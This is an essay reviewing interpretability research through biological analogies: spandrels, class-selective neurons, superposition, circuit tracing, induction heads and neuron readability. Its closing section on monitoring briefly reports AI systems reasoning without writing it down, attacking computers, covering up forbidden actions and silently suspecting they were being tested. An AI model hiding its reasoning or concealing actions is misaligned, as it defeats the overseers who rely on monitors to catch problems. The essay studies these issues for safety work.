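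Others think models can do without weight updates after training. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects argues that continued scaling will produce learning indistinguishable from the way people learn on the job. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast sets out the case in more detail. Training may be extremely inefficient, but its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If in-context learning works over long enough periods, the model never needs to store what it learned in its weights.

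A new employee may take six months or more to become useful. If they take in 50,000 tokens of relevant speech and text each working day, that comes to about 6 million tokens, several times what a million-token context can hold. A model learning the job from its context would therefore need notes that keep the right details. Such notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but may work less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as judging when a cut in a video feels too slow.

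A prompt is also limited to mechanisms the network already has, whereas changing the weights can create new ones. It is unclear how severe this limit is, because some of those mechanisms are very general, such as following written instructions. Tiwari and colleagues report that in-context learning alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights, but that their method, which combines the two, did better than reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that context and weight updates are more useful together, at least for the reasoning tasks they tried.

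Patel no longer expects the obstacle to last long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, so models could become very good at it before they can learn an ordinary job. They might then find better ways for models to learn.

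## What the comparison implies for interpreting trained networks

Nobody designs the mechanisms inside a trained network, so a developer who wants to correct or monitor a model first has to find out what its parts do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this, have borrowed terms such as "circuit", "lesion" and "anatomy", along with kinds of explanation that biologists developed for organisms.

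### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On a common account, this is because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise had no such effect. A claim about function is then partly a claim about past selection, so evidence about the past can count against it.

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists often skipped this check. Their paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* starts with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left where round arches meet at right angles under a dome. Any dome on such arches has them, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that many traits were by-products like the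 spandrels. The human chin, for example, may just result from two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. When one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists tended to invent another instead of considering that the trait might have no purpose.

A trained network's history can play a similar role. A weight has its final value because, at many steps in training, moving it in a particular direction would have lowered the error. If a part of the network formed because of some effect on the error, that effect is its function in roughly the sense that pumping blood is the function of the heart. But a network may stop relying on a part during training without losing it.

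*Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the AI researcher Naomi Saphra, criticizes researchers who examine only the finished model and explain whatever looks meaningful in it. A pattern may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, or a side effect. It may also have been a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before complex eyes. Saphra's remedy takes little extra work. Researchers can repeat the analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

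Disabling a part is not always enough to establish its function. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that any disturbance to it does damage somewhere. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed a similar problem using a simulated 1970s microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Disabling some of them stopped only *Donkey Kong*, but those transistors are not dedicated to that game. Each does a small job, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happened not to need.

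### Neurons that mattered early in training

The clearest example of a leftover comes from image networks, where some neurons respond much more to one category of picture, such as cats, than to others. Researchers have found that disabling these neurons in a finished network does little harm, even though the network appears to need them to recognise that category.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed these neurons through training in ResNet-50, a standard image network. They measured selectivity as

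(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is a neuron's average activity for its favourite category and r its average for all others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell over the next three to five passes, though never to zero. Disabling the most selective neurons also hurt accuracy more in the early passes than later.

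They then added a penalty that discouraged selectivity. Networks penalised from the start ended up significantly less accurate, but those penalised only from the fifth pass through the training data were about as accurate as networks trained without the penalty. The selective neurons therefore resemble the subplate cells of the growing cortex, which help to set up permanent wiring, although most subplate cells then die and the network's neurons remain. Someone who saw only the finished network could easily call these neurons cat detectors or useless, and in either case would miss their role early in training.

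Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance. Some earlier experiments on a smaller network found this, but Ranadive and colleagues found that performance suffered when they penalized selectivity from the start of training, so the timing and perhaps the size of the network matter. The pattern also doesn't hold in the last layers, where selective neurons remained important throughout training. The researchers don't know how the early selective neurons help, but they suspect a crude shortcut, in which later layers pass along category signals from earlier ones before the network has learned anything better.

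### Features and superposition

A researcher can ask what a part is for only after deciding what counts as a part. Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for dividing organisms into traits too casually, and dividing a network into parts raises the same problem. Neurons are the obvious units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

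Many researchers therefore look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. In some language models, for example, adding roughly the same list of numbers turns the representation of "king" into that of "queen" and the representation of "man" into that of "woman".

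*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. Results also depend on how researchers define a feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, one team used a simple weighted sum of activities to tell black pieces from white ones, and it was right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the team looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

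Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about

1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

If 20 unrelated features are active at full strength, reading off any other feature picks up a random error of about √20/64 ≈ 0.07, which is easy to tell apart from a real signal of 1. With 1,000 active features the error would be about 0.49, so superposition works only if few features are active at a time.

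Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is present, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two neurons could represent two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron would respond to both features even though there are no more features than neurons.

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features. This second network reconstructs a layer's activity using a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. Many of these units match a recognisable concept. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that when autoencoders were trained on transformers with random weights, their units scored about as well for ease of explanation as those from trained transformers. Text has a lot of structure, and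 even a random network preserves some of it, so a unit with a clear label may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

Superposition also produces something close to a spandrel. When many features share a crowded space, the weights inevitably let some of them directly influence unrelated ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these connections interference weights and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic, where they work, had earlier found that many connections between features in its Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. Someone reading only the weights might mistake such a connection for a mechanism the model uses.

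### Tracing one answer through a model

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the best-known attempt to describe mechanisms in a commercial model the way a biologist would describe an organism. Its method, circuit tracing, works on one prompt at a time:

1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward parts of the model, made of about 30 million features of which few are active at once.
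2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, and copy the original's attention patterns.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and to the answer. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Discard the weak links and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
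5. Test the diagram by changing the features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for the need to name a capital to activate features that favoured "Austin". A weaker shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it looks up the state as an intermediate step.

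A second example concerns how far people can trust a model's account of its own workings. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This mismatch makes sense given how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but it developed its own way of adding because that lowered its error during training.

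The team reported that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only part of the mechanism. Without corrections, the substitute model's top next token matched the original's only about half the time. Because the method copies the original model's attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to those tokens, which in some tasks is the main question. The published examples therefore show that the method can explain some behaviors, but most of the network remains unexplained, as in an animal with a few well-understood reflexes and a mostly unmapped brain.

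### Following a circuit as it forms

Developmental interpretability applies Saphra's advice systematically. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares ordinary interpretability to adult anatomy and developmental interpretability to embryology, because the latter follows mechanisms as they form, compete and replace one another.

The most studied case is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by copying. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Around the same time, the models got much better at using context, as measured by how much lower their error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues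 proposed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning.

Later experiments on small networks explain why the change is so sudden. An induction head needs an earlier head to attend to the previous token and copy it forward, and must then match and copy correctly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides this process into five computations in three groups and studies each computation by holding parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training, a method called "artificial optogenetics" after the technique of switching neurons on and off with light. The error falls abruptly because the groups depend on one another. In a simpler setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces training to 19 numbers, of which only three grow large. Those three make up the induction head, which forms slightly faster when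 training can't change the other 16.

Olsson's larger claim has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which compute a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite word". Copying that summary into a prompt without examples can get the model to do the task. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case. Disabling function vector heads badly hurt performance. Disabling induction heads seemed to hurt it too, but some of those heads were also function vector heads. When they spared the strongest function vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

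Yin and Steinhardt trace much of the disagreement to Olsson's measure, the gap in error between early and late tokens. That gap depends more on induction heads in most models, while learning a task from examples depends more on function vector heads. People had called both "in-context learning". Saphra suggests that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. This test is useful, but here a structure and a measured ability did arise together, and researchers still credited the structure with a different ability that had the same name.

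Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. Biology has many such changes of function. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn. Nobody has tested this by blocking induction heads early in training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

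A mechanism can also persist while its parts change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checks every head at many checkpoints in three models with about a billion weights. In one model, the ability to complete repeated patterns appears after only 6 billion tokens, but the heads responsible for it keep changing for the rest of training. Even some dominant induction heads lose the induction pattern. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore be true of one checkpoint but not the next, even though the model behaves the same way.

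### Stages of training and stages of childhood

Following induction heads requires researchers to know what they are looking for. The local learning coefficient, a measure from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, can show that something has changed without specifying what. It describes how much freedom the weights have to vary without raising the error. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose error is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

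ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the error is just a², then b can take any value, and the allowed settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer things about the weights have to be exactly right. In a real network, researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly, pulling them back towards low error, and recording how far the error rises on average.

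Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this coefficient in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, and used the flat points in its curve to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, and then longer common phrases. Next it formed heads that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, and in the last stage it gradually refined what it had learned. The coefficient rose during most stages, as it should if the network was adding structure. But it can't identify that structure, so the researchers had to use other tests. Estimates of the coefficient also depend on how far and how fast the weights are allowed to move during estimation.

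*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) visualizes the training of a similar two-layer model. It measures how each attention head responds to different tokens and plots the tokens on a map, where they form a long body with a back and a belly. As the induction circuit develops, the body thickens and tokens in repeated patterns separate from the rest. The method can also find structure that nobody was looking for, such as a "fin" of tokens related to counting spaces. The anatomical names are only a comparison, since reducing many measurements to a flat map distorts distances, and nothing in the model corresponds to the signals that an embryo's cells use to determine their position.

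Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King (2023) trained 48 small language models and compared the order in which the models learned grammatical skills with the order seen in the speech of 54 children. The models learned the skills in a consistent order, and some, but not all, of the stages matched the children's. In a review, Kendiukhov also finds the parallels between training and human development illuminating.

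These parallels are weak evidence that the two processes work alike. Almost any learner will master short, common patterns earlier than long, rare ones, so we should expect some agreement even between very different systems. Where frequency matters less, the match often fails. For example, small models from the BabyLM project learn words in a different order from children. Kendiukhov also describes how models acquiring facts during further pretraining first form a rough circuit in the middle and deeper layers, while the shallow layers improve later. In the human cortex, by contrast, sensory regions generally mature before prefrontal ones. Layers aren't brain regions, so this contrast proves little, but it shows how easily someone could select only the similarities.

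### Complete measurements and several explanations

Networks are much easier to experiment on than animals. A researcher can record every unit, restart a model from exactly the same state thousands of times, and undo any damage. Saphra makes particular use of repeated training with different random starting weights. If an internal structure accompanies better generalisation across many runs, the two are more likely to be connected than if they appear together in a single model. A biologist can't rerun the evolution of mammals. But companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers can hardly ever compare several training runs of a large model.

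Even complete measurements may not lead to a single explanation. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit that controls the rhythm of a lobster's stomach, trying about 20 million combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. More than 450,000 combinations, many of them very different from each other, produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals. Averaging measurements from many healthy animals might therefore give a circuit that doesn't work.

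Artificial networks can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that small networks can learn addition with wrap-around in at least two ways, which they named "clock" and "pizza", depending on details such as the architecture. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found a more awkward problem, which is that even a single network can have many competing explanations. They trained tiny networks on logic tasks and searched exhaustively for explanations that passed the usual tests. Many different subcircuits reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and many different accounts of what the parts computed fitted each subcircuit.

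The remaining candidate explanations may differ only in wording. If they make different predictions, researchers can choose between them by testing new inputs or interventions. For example, the two skull networks draw the same picture but respond differently when a single weight changes. Likewise, a good explanation of a language model should predict what happens after fine-tuning, or on a kind of prompt that wasn't used to find the explanation.

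### The case that neurons are readable after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that originally made superposition seem necessary. The circuit appeared to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense because of faults in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

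In language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had reported that 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

Training history explains the remaining mixtures. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model this combination looks arbitrary, but the checkpoints show how one use led to another. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Saphra asked for this kind of explanation, but it carries the risk that Gould and Lewontin described, because people are good at finding a link between almost any two things. In a stronger test, one group would use an early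 checkpoint to predict what a neuron will detect next, and another group would identify what it came to detect without knowing the prediction. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

Other teams have found support for part of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. It also traced circuits directly on the neurons, which would avoid the need for an imperfect substitute network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. In each case it adds "John",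 for John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

A network may be hard to read as a whole even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that in one model with expert routing, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

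| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Goodfire test had also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. These figures don't establish whether each neuron has a single function, and a single answer may depend mainly on a small fraction of the neurons needed to process a token. But a full account of how a large model processes one token would still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear label. Knowledge could also be fractured despite clear labels, since ten clearly labeled neurons could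 each handle the same rule in a different context.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer have a complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make AI safer and on which it could measure progress.

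Anthropic's team followed a year later, shifting its focus from decomposing networks into parts to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

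*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the tools behind this shift, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns activations into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the recovery more accurate. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. Investigators with the tool were also better at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

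The training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be recovered, and these may not be true. A fluent description is even more tempting to believe than a labelled neuron. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Doctors rely on many tests without understanding every mechanism behind them, but they can check those tests on patients whose diagnosis they know from other evidence. Deliberately misaligned models allow some similar checks on interpretability tools, though it is uncertain how well these models represent faults that arise by accident in training.

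*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing in part that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It cites progress on sparse circuits, which researchers obtain by training models with most of their weights held at zero. This constraint resembles the connection cost that made Clune's simulated networks modular. If this training method works at scale, developers could make networks easier to understand as they train them and would have less to interpret afterwards.
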